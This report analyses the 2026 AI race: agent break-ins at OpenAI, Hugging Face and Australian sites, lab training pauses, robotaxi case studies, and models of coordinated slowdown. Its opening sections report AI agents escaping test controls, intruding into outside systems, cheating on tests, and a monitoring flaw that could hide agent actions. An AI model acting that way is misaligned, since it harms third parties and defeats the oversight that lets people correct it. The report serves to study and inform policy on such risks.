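In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person had directed them to attack anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident largely to agents trying to cheat on their tests.

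OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pause in the company's *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. The pause lasted two weeks for its latest models intended for release and longer for its largest planned training run, while smaller runs continued. The company wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either.

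Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Like OpenAI, it had deliberately run them without their normal safeguards against cyberattacks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that in one case an outside partner had also set up the test incorrectly, which gave the model internet access. Anthropic paused some of its training and testing. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk training environments had to wait for human review, which was also a bottleneck at the software company.

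Some of Anthropic's spending on control came before these disclosures. Gizmodo reports that from early April the company moved about 150 product engineers, among other staff, to work on security, reliability and privacy. Those engineers would otherwise have been improving products that customers pay for.

The table lists the main pauses of 2026.

| Company and time | What stopped | For how long |
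|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July break-in | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, after the July break-in | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Some reinforcement learning, and cybersecurity tests | Most training had resumed by 31 August, but tests by outside partners had no restart date |
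| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's September pause followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

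Also in September, OpenAI told the Australian government that in June one of its agents had gained access to a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI says it learned of this only in August and that the agent reached no patient records. At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that the company should have informed those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data, some of it not public, on at least five Australian government websites. Worldwide, the company had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

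OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for such incidents. That comes to about $15 million a month, less than half a percent of its revenue. Kwon also told the hearing that OpenAI now used a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to improve how well its models behave as intended. No outsider has confirmed that figure, which would be at least twice the 5 percent assigned to safety in Gan's race scenario.

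Lost sales may have cost OpenAI much more. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company said it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in GPT-6 Astra and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. It released the model in September but gave only a handful of partners access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales to companies defending themselves against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI was therefore holding back some of the abilities these customers were most likely to pay for.

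Then OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. By the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was running about $1 billion a month below its internal outlook. If shelving the model caused the whole gap, the decision cost OpenAI more than 60 times as much each month as the search for incidents. It probably caused only part of the gap, since the cool reception of GPT-6.2 likely contributed, but even a tenth of the gap would be several times the cost of the search.

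### Whether the cost slowed the companies down

Losing control has made training slower as well as more expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If a training run consisted entirely of monitored activity and the company had no spare chips, a ten-week run would take twelve weeks. Two weeks is a substantial delay when rivals are so close, and it would recur with every run, unlike a single pause.

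The pauses look less costly. OpenAI announced on 18 August that its largest run was on hold and restarted it ten days later. The September pause was just as brief. Axios, reporting on Anthropic's pause, wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping", and both released new models in November.

A short pause doesn't prove that a company was careless, because it may have fixed the problem quickly. But OpenAI itself decided when its repairs were good enough. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed its internal safeguards and found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions hidden from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

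A rough calculation suggests why a company might accept the cost of monitoring but not a long pause. In the earlier example of a new agent with weak customer loyalty, a two-week lead might be worth around $0.5 billion. If monitoring delays a model by two weeks and cuts the chance of a serious incident from 50 to 5 percent, it pays for itself when an incident would cost the company more than about $1.1 billion. A search for incidents at $15 million a month would take years to reach that amount, but a month or two without a new flagship might cost the company that much. A three-month pause could cost several times as much as a two-week delay, and it may do little more to prevent incidents once the worst faults are fixed.

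On this evidence, the incidents led companies to spend more on control and delay particular models by weeks, but none of them stopped competing. They resumed most work as soon as they considered it safe enough, and competition gave them a reason to decide this early. The clearest exception is that OpenAI shelved a nearly finished model that it could have sold. Anthropic's November delay also went further than OpenAI's pauses, although it came as company leaders were calling for the whole industry to slow down.

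Companies also have a reason to present a rival's pause as a weakness. When OpenAI announced its two-week pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. If customers believe such claims, a company that stops to fix a problem and says so may lose business to one that has the same problem and keeps quiet.

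### Why customers' caution comes too late

The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so customers could not punish the company by refusing to buy it. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or the products they used, so customers had little reason of their own to complain.

OpenAI had built strong safeguards where customers would notice a failure, but it had not used them in the July tests. After the incident, it repeated this kind of test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT. The models were then more than 100 times less likely to break into the systems around them.

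Testers have a good reason to remove some safeguards, since they want to know what a model could do without them, but that doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring the tests. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warning signs inside the company. One team noticed in late May that an agent had reached the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how serious it was. They fixed the immediate fault, and the tests resumed. OpenAI blames poor escalation and does not say that anyone was hurrying to beat a rival. Still, stopping the tests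 to investigate would have delayed research, and a company in a race is less willing to accept a delay whose benefit is uncertain.

Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A customer who asked to see the results before buying would not have learned about the problem either.

Concern for its reputation makes a lab careful only if customers are likely to find out about its failures. When control fails inside a company, whether customers find out depends partly on the company's honesty. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not reported it. A lab that investigates its agents thoroughly and tells everyone affected will therefore appear to have more incidents than one that does not investigate.

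Large customers could demand better internal controls in their contracts, as many already do for data security. But they would share the extra cost while most of the benefit went to outsiders, so each customer can reasonably leave the demand to someone else.

Governments have more reason to protect outsiders. Australia plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would require AI companies to report such incidents immediately, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí*. A new regulator would independently evaluate models, oversee safety controls during development and after release, and be able to impose penalties. Customers would learn about a failure sooner if companies had to report it, but only oversight during development could catch one before an agent reached somebody else's systems.

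## Self-driving cars: how speed, trust and control played out in one industry

Self-driving cars give a clearer record than the AI labs of what happens to companies that hurry and companies that wait, because the cars fail on public streets, in front of witnesses, and often under a permit that an official can withdraw. An AI lab can lose control of an agent during a test without anyone outside the lab finding out. Uber, Cruise, Waymo and Tesla each hoped to lead the market for *robotaxis*, taxis that drive themselves. Of the four, only Waymo and Tesla were still developing them in late 2026.

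### Uber removes the second operator

Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive, believed that coming second would destroy the company, because a rival without drivers to pay could undercut every fare. He said in an interview in Business Insider's *Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars* that if Uber wasn't "tied for first", it would soon be "no longer a thing". His belief corresponds to an enmity close to 1 in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the level at which a follower has least reason to be careful. Uber also started late, setting up its self-driving unit only in 2015. Kalanick said in 2016 that Google had been working on self-driving cars for eight years, according to the World Economic Forum's *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick* (2016).

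Uber kept control of its test cars by putting two people in each. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and the other recorded what the software did. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. The company told the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates accidents, that a new tablet had made recording simpler and that the change let it run more cars (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, used two people.

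On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at 45 miles an hour. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, and Uber's own software did not brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, but relied on the operator to act. Until about a second before the impact, the operator was looking down towards her phone, where her account was streaming a television show.

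The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings, even though earlier checks had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

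Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended the company's permission to test a week later. When Uber resumed in December 2018, it put two people in each car and drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. The crash stopped Uber's road tests for nine months, longer than the few months in which it had run more cars by removing the second person.

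The damage to trust probably spread beyond Uber. AAA, an American motoring organisation, found in surveys that the share of drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in spring 2018. A fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system in the same month as Herzberg's death may also have contributed to the rise.

Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, a start-up, in December 2020. As part of the deal, Uber invested $400 million in Aurora and received a stake of about 26 percent, according to Smart Cities Dive (2020). Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020) reports that the sale valued the unit at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion the year before. The pandemic had cut demand for Uber's rides by then, so the crash was probably only one reason for the sale. Contrary to Kalanick's prediction,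 Uber survived without being first, and in October 2023 it began offering rides in Waymo's cars through its app.

### What Cruise told regulators

General Motors told investors in 2021 that Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary, could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. With no one in the driver's seat to take over, Cruise relied on remote staff and limits on where its cars could go.

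On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet, seriously injuring her, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

At meetings with officials the next day, Cruise played or tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging. Cruise later acknowledged that its staff did not mention the dragging aloud, even though transmission problems kept some officials from seeing it. The blogger Luu, summarising an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, writes that this happened in three meetings. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the original collision.

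California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired, concluded that nobody had meant to deceive regulators, but called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", according to EV inFocus' *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry*. The finding about intent now looks too generous, because Cruise admitted in November 2024 to giving federal investigators a false report.

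The fines were small compared with the loss of Cruise's permits, which took away the business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Cruise faced a possible penalty of $1.5 million over the alleged cover-up and offered to pay $75,000, Fortune (2024) reported. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Cruise might have failed even without the collision, but it never regained the position it lost while its cars were off the road.

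### Waymo expands slowly

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, reported its first million miles without a human driver only in February 2023. By Kalanick's count, that was about fifteen years after Google began. The total had reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026. Waymo enters one area at a time, and in California it needs official approval for each expansion. Remote staff can respond when a car requests help with an unusual situation, but the car still does the driving.

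Waymo publishes a comparison between its cars and human drivers, and lets other researchers download the data. The table shows how many crashes Waymo's cars had over 271.3 million miles, and roughly how many the company estimates average local drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
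|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury when one vehicle ran into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Because there were only three serious crashes, luck could explain part of the result. But even if Waymo's true rate were high enough to produce nine over that distance, which is about the highest rate consistent with three crashes, it would still be roughly 85 percent below the human rate. The distance is too short for firm conclusions about deaths alone. American roads see slightly more than one death per 100 million miles, so only about three deaths would be expected if humans drove the same distance.

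Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, but peer-reviewed journals have published their methods, and companies must report such crashes to the federal government. The researchers took the human rates from police records in the same areas, gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, and raised the figure for reported injuries because people don't report every crash.

The comparison group includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. A study with the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo with people driving recent models, which is a harder test. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer insurance claims for injuries than those drivers. Waymo collaborated on that study too, but with this much evidence, it is hard to doubt that its cars are considerably safer than average drivers on the city streets they use.

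The figures leave out freeways, where Waymo has had repeated problems. It began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025 and stopped in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June to correct the fault and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

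Nobody was hurt in either incident, but the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and banned it on 11 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the faults. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide and filed two more recalls. Engadget points out that losing freeways can change how Waymo's rides compare with Uber's or Lyft's in length and price.

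Riders and bystanders may see the same safety record differently, because bystanders can see more crashes as a fleet grows even if each trip becomes safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while crashes per mile fell. One passenger told CBS News that he thought he would die when his car sped up in a construction zone in May while police pursued it.

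Many people still pay to ride. By early October 2026, Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week with over 4,000 cars in 15 American markets, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026), a reposted CNBC article. These numbers predate the freeway ban and reflect the trust of people who choose to ride, not of pedestrians who have to share the street with the cars.

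### Tesla launches with monitors

In 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that more than a million of the company's robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla did not launch a service until June 2025, when it started a small one in Austin with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car to watch the software and step in if needed. Texas's relatively lax rules suited a quick launch. A successful service could win back investors while Tesla's ordinary car sales were weak.

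The monitors let Tesla deploy before it was ready to run the cars without anyone inside to intervene. But Tesla still paid an employee for every ride, so it got the publicity of a launch without the main saving. It began removing the monitors in January 2026. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that by August, more than a year after the launch, the Austin fleet appeared to be operating without them.

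In September 2026, Tesla introduced the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over. One day after the launch, federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether it meets safety standards. Early passengers complained about long waits and about cars that picked them up or dropped them off in the wrong place.

Tesla's robotaxis have driven too few miles for a comparison like Waymo's. They had covered 608,130 miles in Dallas without a monitor by 18 October, according to a company safety report cited in Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). At the human crash rate that Waymo uses for Austin, ordinary drivers would have about two injury crashes over that distance. A fleet could easily have none by luck, or have four and still be no worse than average. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the newsletter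 writer Motorhead (2026) argues from federal reports that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles driven. He is a critic of Tesla, and with so few miles, a handful of crashes can change the rate a lot.

By mid-November 2026, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas and Waymo had 1,321, though Teslarati notes that a registered car may not be carrying passengers. Tesla opened Cybercab rides in Dallas on 19 November and had begun inviting some customers to buy the car for their own use. Tesla was growing quickly, but Waymo operated in many more cities.

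### Did the careful company win?

Waymo took the longest to expand and has the best safety record, but this does not show that care won the market. Waymo also started years before Uber, and its parent company, Alphabet, could afford a long wait. That money may explain both Waymo's care and its survival. Care did not keep Argo AI open. The company, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, had no crash like Uber's or scandal like Cruise's, but it closed in 2022 because its owners would not keep paying.

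Chance could also produce this result. If two of the four companies had failed at random, the most careful one would still have survived half the time. The companies don't divide neatly into careful and careless either. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses, and it returned to freeways in July 2026 with a correction that proved inadequate. Tesla kept human monitors in its cars for months even though removing them would have saved money.

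The contest is not over. Waymo leads in paid rides, which is better than most market pioneers manage, but that lead does not guarantee profit. If Tesla can build acceptable robotaxis much more cheaply, it may overtake Waymo, which waited longer and tested more.

The cases better support the claim that a safety failure seriously harms a company when outsiders can see it and stop the company. Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after its crash, and California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after its collision. In the earlier reputation model, a lab could expect to escape blame for skipping tests because customers might never trace a fault to the skipped tests. Uber and Cruise could not hide their collisions, although Cruise nearly concealed the worst part of its own.

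### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Human supervision of AI agents has almost the same weakness as human supervision of self-driving cars. The NTSB describes the Tempe operator's inattention as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people stop paying attention to a system that usually works. An employee who approves an agent's hundredth harmless action without reading it makes the same mistake. Companies also have the same incentive to reduce supervision. Uber could run more cars with only one operator in each, just as a software company can release more code by checking less of it.

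Tests can hurt outsiders before customers have a product to judge. Uber's car in Tempe carried no passengers, and the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release. In both industries, the company has most of the evidence about what went wrong. Cruise had the video, and OpenAI had the records of its agents' intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. Regulators need the power to demand complete records, because a company under pressure may hand over only the part that helps its case.

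A fault in shared software can also affect every copy at once, which is why Waymo had to recall almost its whole fleet. But the physical damage from a faulty car is limited: it might kill several people, but it cannot copy itself or break into a distant company, and it does not search for a way out of its permitted area. A general-purpose agent can do much more harm before anyone intervenes, especially if many copies work together.

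Regulators can measure a self-driving car's safety by counting its crashes per mile and comparing that rate with human drivers'. There is no comparable record for most of the work that agents do, because human mistakes such as misreading an invoice or deleting the wrong file aren't reported to the police as crashes are. Tasks are also a less consistent unit than miles, since one might be a two-minute email and another a week of programming. People harmed by an agent may not even know that it caused their loss, whereas the harm to people in Tempe and San Francisco was obvious.

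The missing comparison also weakens the case for releasing AI early. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. If human drivers would cause 1,000 serious crashes a year on certain routes, cars that are 10 percent safer would prevent 200 over two years, and the company could still replace their software with a better version afterwards. This argument depends on good evidence that the cars are already safer than people, which Uber did not have in 2018. A language model that might help someone plan a cyberattack does not replace a human whose safety record could serve as a comparison, and one early disaster could outweigh years of small benefits.

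Permits can also restrict cars more precisely than AI systems. California could ban Waymo from freeways and let it continue on city streets. Under new state rules, local emergency officials can also order driverless cars out of an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. In June 2026, by contrast, a US order aimed only at foreign nationals led Anthropic to suspend two Claude models for everyone. AI regulators could come closer to California's approach by licensing particular uses, such as allowing an agent to write code but not to install it on a hospital's computers.

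Companies can choose where to test self-driving cars, and Austin's popularity suggests that lenient rules attract them. A stricter state can keep those cars off its own roads, but it has much less protection against an AI agent, which can reach computers in the state from a data centre anywhere.

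## Agreements to slow down together

A company that wants to slow down has a reason to wait until its rivals slow down too. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote both men and ask why such coordination is hard.

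A lab that slows down alone loses market share, and its rivals' systems stay as dangerous as before. If its rivals soon follow, it loses little and everyone is safer. Its decision depends on how dangerous the technology is, whether it expects its rivals to follow, and how quickly each lab can see what the others are doing.

### When two companies can pace each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at less than full speed. Once the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both companies face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety research does.

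Suppose a company's own progress at full speed adds 20 percent a year to its profits, and equally fast progress by its rival subtracts 16 percent. If both race, their profits grow by 4 percent a year. If safety research moves at half of full speed and both companies keep to that pace, their profits grow by 2 percent a year. Racing therefore adds only 2 percentage points to each company's growth, so both are better off keeping to the slower pace if the hazard from racing is above 2 percent a year.

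Now suppose that one company is slightly ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. The leader can keep AI from getting ahead of safety research by slowing to half speed for a while. It gives up 10 points of its own growth, while the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above 10 percent a year.

| Hazard when AI is ahead of safety research | What can last |
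|---|---|
| Below 2 percent a year | Only racing |
| 2 to 10 percent a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10 percent a year | Only pacing |

In general, the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, α is the growth a company gains from its own full-speed progress, and β is the growth it loses when its rival progresses at full speed.

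In the middle range, both companies can end up racing even though both would be better off pacing. With a hazard of 5 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent a year, pacing is worth about 33 years of current profits to each company and racing about 17. But a company that expects its rival to race does best by racing too. This also makes a threat to race believable, so both can keep pacing if each is ready to race as soon as the other does.

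Stronger rivalry makes pacing easier to sustain in this model. If the rival's progress took away 19 percent instead of 16, the companies would gain almost nothing by racing together, and the lower cutoff would fall from 2 to 0.5 percent. But the upper cutoff would stay at 10 percent, so the companies could still get stuck racing.

Pacing also fails if safety research starts too far behind, because existing systems remain dangerous while the companies wait. With a hazard of 5 percent, two equally capable companies in the example would pause if safety research could catch up within about 12.5 years. If it needed longer, they would keep racing even if they trusted each other completely.

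The model assumes that both companies know the hazard. If one company put it at 1 percent a year and the other at 5 percent, they would disagree about whether pacing was worthwhile. The model also assumes that safety research advances at the same rate however much the companies spend on it.

### Hidden models

A lab can break a pacing agreement in secret because it may have a model for months before most outsiders can use it, as was the case with Anthropic's Mythos. When Fudenberg and Koh add such a delay to their model, a company that cheats builds a lead before its rival finds out, and keeps it even if the rival then races too.

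In the example, the longest delay at which pacing still holds depends heavily on the hazard. It is about 11 years at a hazard of 5 percent, two years at 2.5 percent and five months at 2.1 percent. In a faster market, where growth, discounting and the hazard were all ten times as high, the five months would become two weeks. Above the upper cutoff, pacing holds whatever the delay, because a company would not want to race even if nobody were watching.

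An outside evaluator working inside a lab could shorten or remove the delay before a rival notices cheating. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, since a company has less to gain from cheating if it knows its rival would notice at once.

### Whether the rival would stop

*Racing to Ruin* instead assumes that a company that stops can't start again, and that the danger comes only from developing stronger technology, so the danger ends when both companies have stopped. If each company sees immediately when the other stops and knows that the other is rational, neither goes beyond the point where the danger outweighs the gain from pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped. A company can stop there knowing that its rival will see this and have no reason to go on.

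If companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop loses ground while the other continues. When the delay is long enough, both may race forever although both would rather stop. When the delay is short, they do stop, but they race slightly too long because each would like to stop second.

Doubt about whether a rival would ever stop harms an agreement to slow down more than delays in getting news do. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company may be one that never stops, whatever the danger, such as a lab run by people who think the danger is imaginary. A rational company can then stop first and hope that its rival follows, or both can stop on an agreed date.

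When news that a company has stopped travels faster, stopping first becomes more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But faster news can undermine an agreed date, because each company is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other really stopped, and faster news shortens that wait. The paper's numerical example, if its rates are yearly, can be applied to two companies that each see about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If news takes more than 2.3 years on average, both can stop on an agreed date. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, neither ever stops. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first is worthwhile.

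An 8 percent chance that the rival is rational is enough only because the technology in this example has a 63 percent chance of causing disaster within a year. If the chance of disaster within a year were 45 percent and news took six months to arrive, a company would need to see about a 19 percent chance that its rival was rational.

Trust also makes two rational companies less likely to misjudge each other. Once stopping first is worthwhile, if the odds that a rival is rational double, the chance that two rational companies race forever is at most a quarter.

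### When knowing more about rivals raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model of the race, the team with the highest score wins, and only the winner's safety level matters. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Enmity and maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
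|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Two teams that know they are close can see that a small cut in safety would decide the race, but a team that knows nothing can't tell whether dropping a precaution would win the race or only make a victory more dangerous. The second row shows an exception that Armstrong and colleagues note. When enmity is low and skipping precautions helps a team a lot, public information can be safer than private information, because a clear leader learns that it can be careful and still win.

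The two sets of results concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are before choosing a safety level once, and this knowledge can start a race between close rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies learn whether a rival has slowed down or sped up and can respond, which lets them reward restraint and punish cheating.

Armstrong and colleagues' result also depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager study races in which a small lead only improves the odds of winning in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They find that information can increase or reduce the danger, since rivals who learn that they are far apart may compete less. An early draft of that work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*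 (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), found public information more dangerous than private information only when small leads were highly decisive. The draft's model also allows the loser's system to cause a disaster, which makes the race more dangerous, partly because each side is tempted to rely on the other's safety work.

For an AI agreement, this suggests that inspectors should report whether each lab is keeping to the limit and reveal as little as possible about how good its unreleased models are. The two may be hard to separate, because a lab's progress is also the best evidence of its speed.

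### One lab, every lab, or open research

In Gan's three-lab race, where a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, one lab slowing down alone reduces the probability of catastrophe by 27 percent as much as a common rule would. If one lab cuts research from 50 percent of its computing power to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three labs make the full cut. Most of the drop to 57 percent comes from the lower risk at the careful lab itself, since the probability would have fallen to about 61 percent even if its rivals had not slowed down.

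A milder cut is also less effective when only one lab makes it. If one lab goes down to 10 percent research, the probability falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent under a common rule at that level.

Requiring more safety research without limiting speed also leaves most of the danger. In Gan's model, if every lab has to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls to 53.6 percent. It falls to 4.1 percent if the labs also follow a common rule on speed. Without that rule, the labs respond to the lower danger by racing harder, and put all the rest of their computing power into research. Real labs could not take all of that computing power away from their customers, but the model gives no value to serving them.

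A voluntary promise to follow the common rule would not hold in Gan's model, because every lab would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful because the companies in their model can watch each other and retaliate, whereas Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole period.

Gan finds one other way to end the race, which is for every lab to publish all its findings about capabilities immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added, because its findings would make every lab's models stronger. The labs would slow to the pace that a common rule would set, without anyone imposing a limit.

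Gan points out that real publication would fall short of this. A lab that publishes after six months keeps a six-month head start, and research that it never publishes gives it a private reason to hurry. Foreign rivals could also use the findings. Releasing a model's weights is not enough either, since they don't reveal everything the lab learned in making it.

A *windfall clause* is a promise to give away part of an enormous profit. How much it would slow the race depends on who gets the money. If the winner in Gan's baseline shared half of the prize equally among all three labs, the part they compete for would fall from half to a quarter of the industry's value. For a prize of that size, Gan calculates a 49 percent probability of catastrophe. If the winner instead gave the same amount to charity, the losing labs would be no better off, and the probability would stay above 53 percent, assuming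 the labs placed no value on the donation.

Companies would have to sign a profit-sharing agreement before they knew who would win the race, and the winner would have to pay after it had become very powerful. Sharing profits with rivals would also look much like a cartel.

### What companies and governments promised in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, it called on the US government to support international work on ways of pacing AI. The signers asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown by a set date, and as employees they cannot commit their companies to either.

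Amodei went further in his September essay, proposing outside evaluators inside the labs, a coordinated pace for the industry, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Hassabis and Musk also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

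The labs' promise to give evaluators access was the most useful, because it could let rivals see whether a lab was keeping to a limit. But there was no common limit to check, and the blogger thezvi complained that evaluators were not getting the promised access.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company committed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team make sure these controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards.

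The Accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results. It also doesn't cover speed, so each lab still gains as much by hurrying. Gan concludes that the Accord won't slow the race, although its audits could lower the risk by improving safety work. According to the text, the steps might later become law, but each lab would still be free to choose its own speed.

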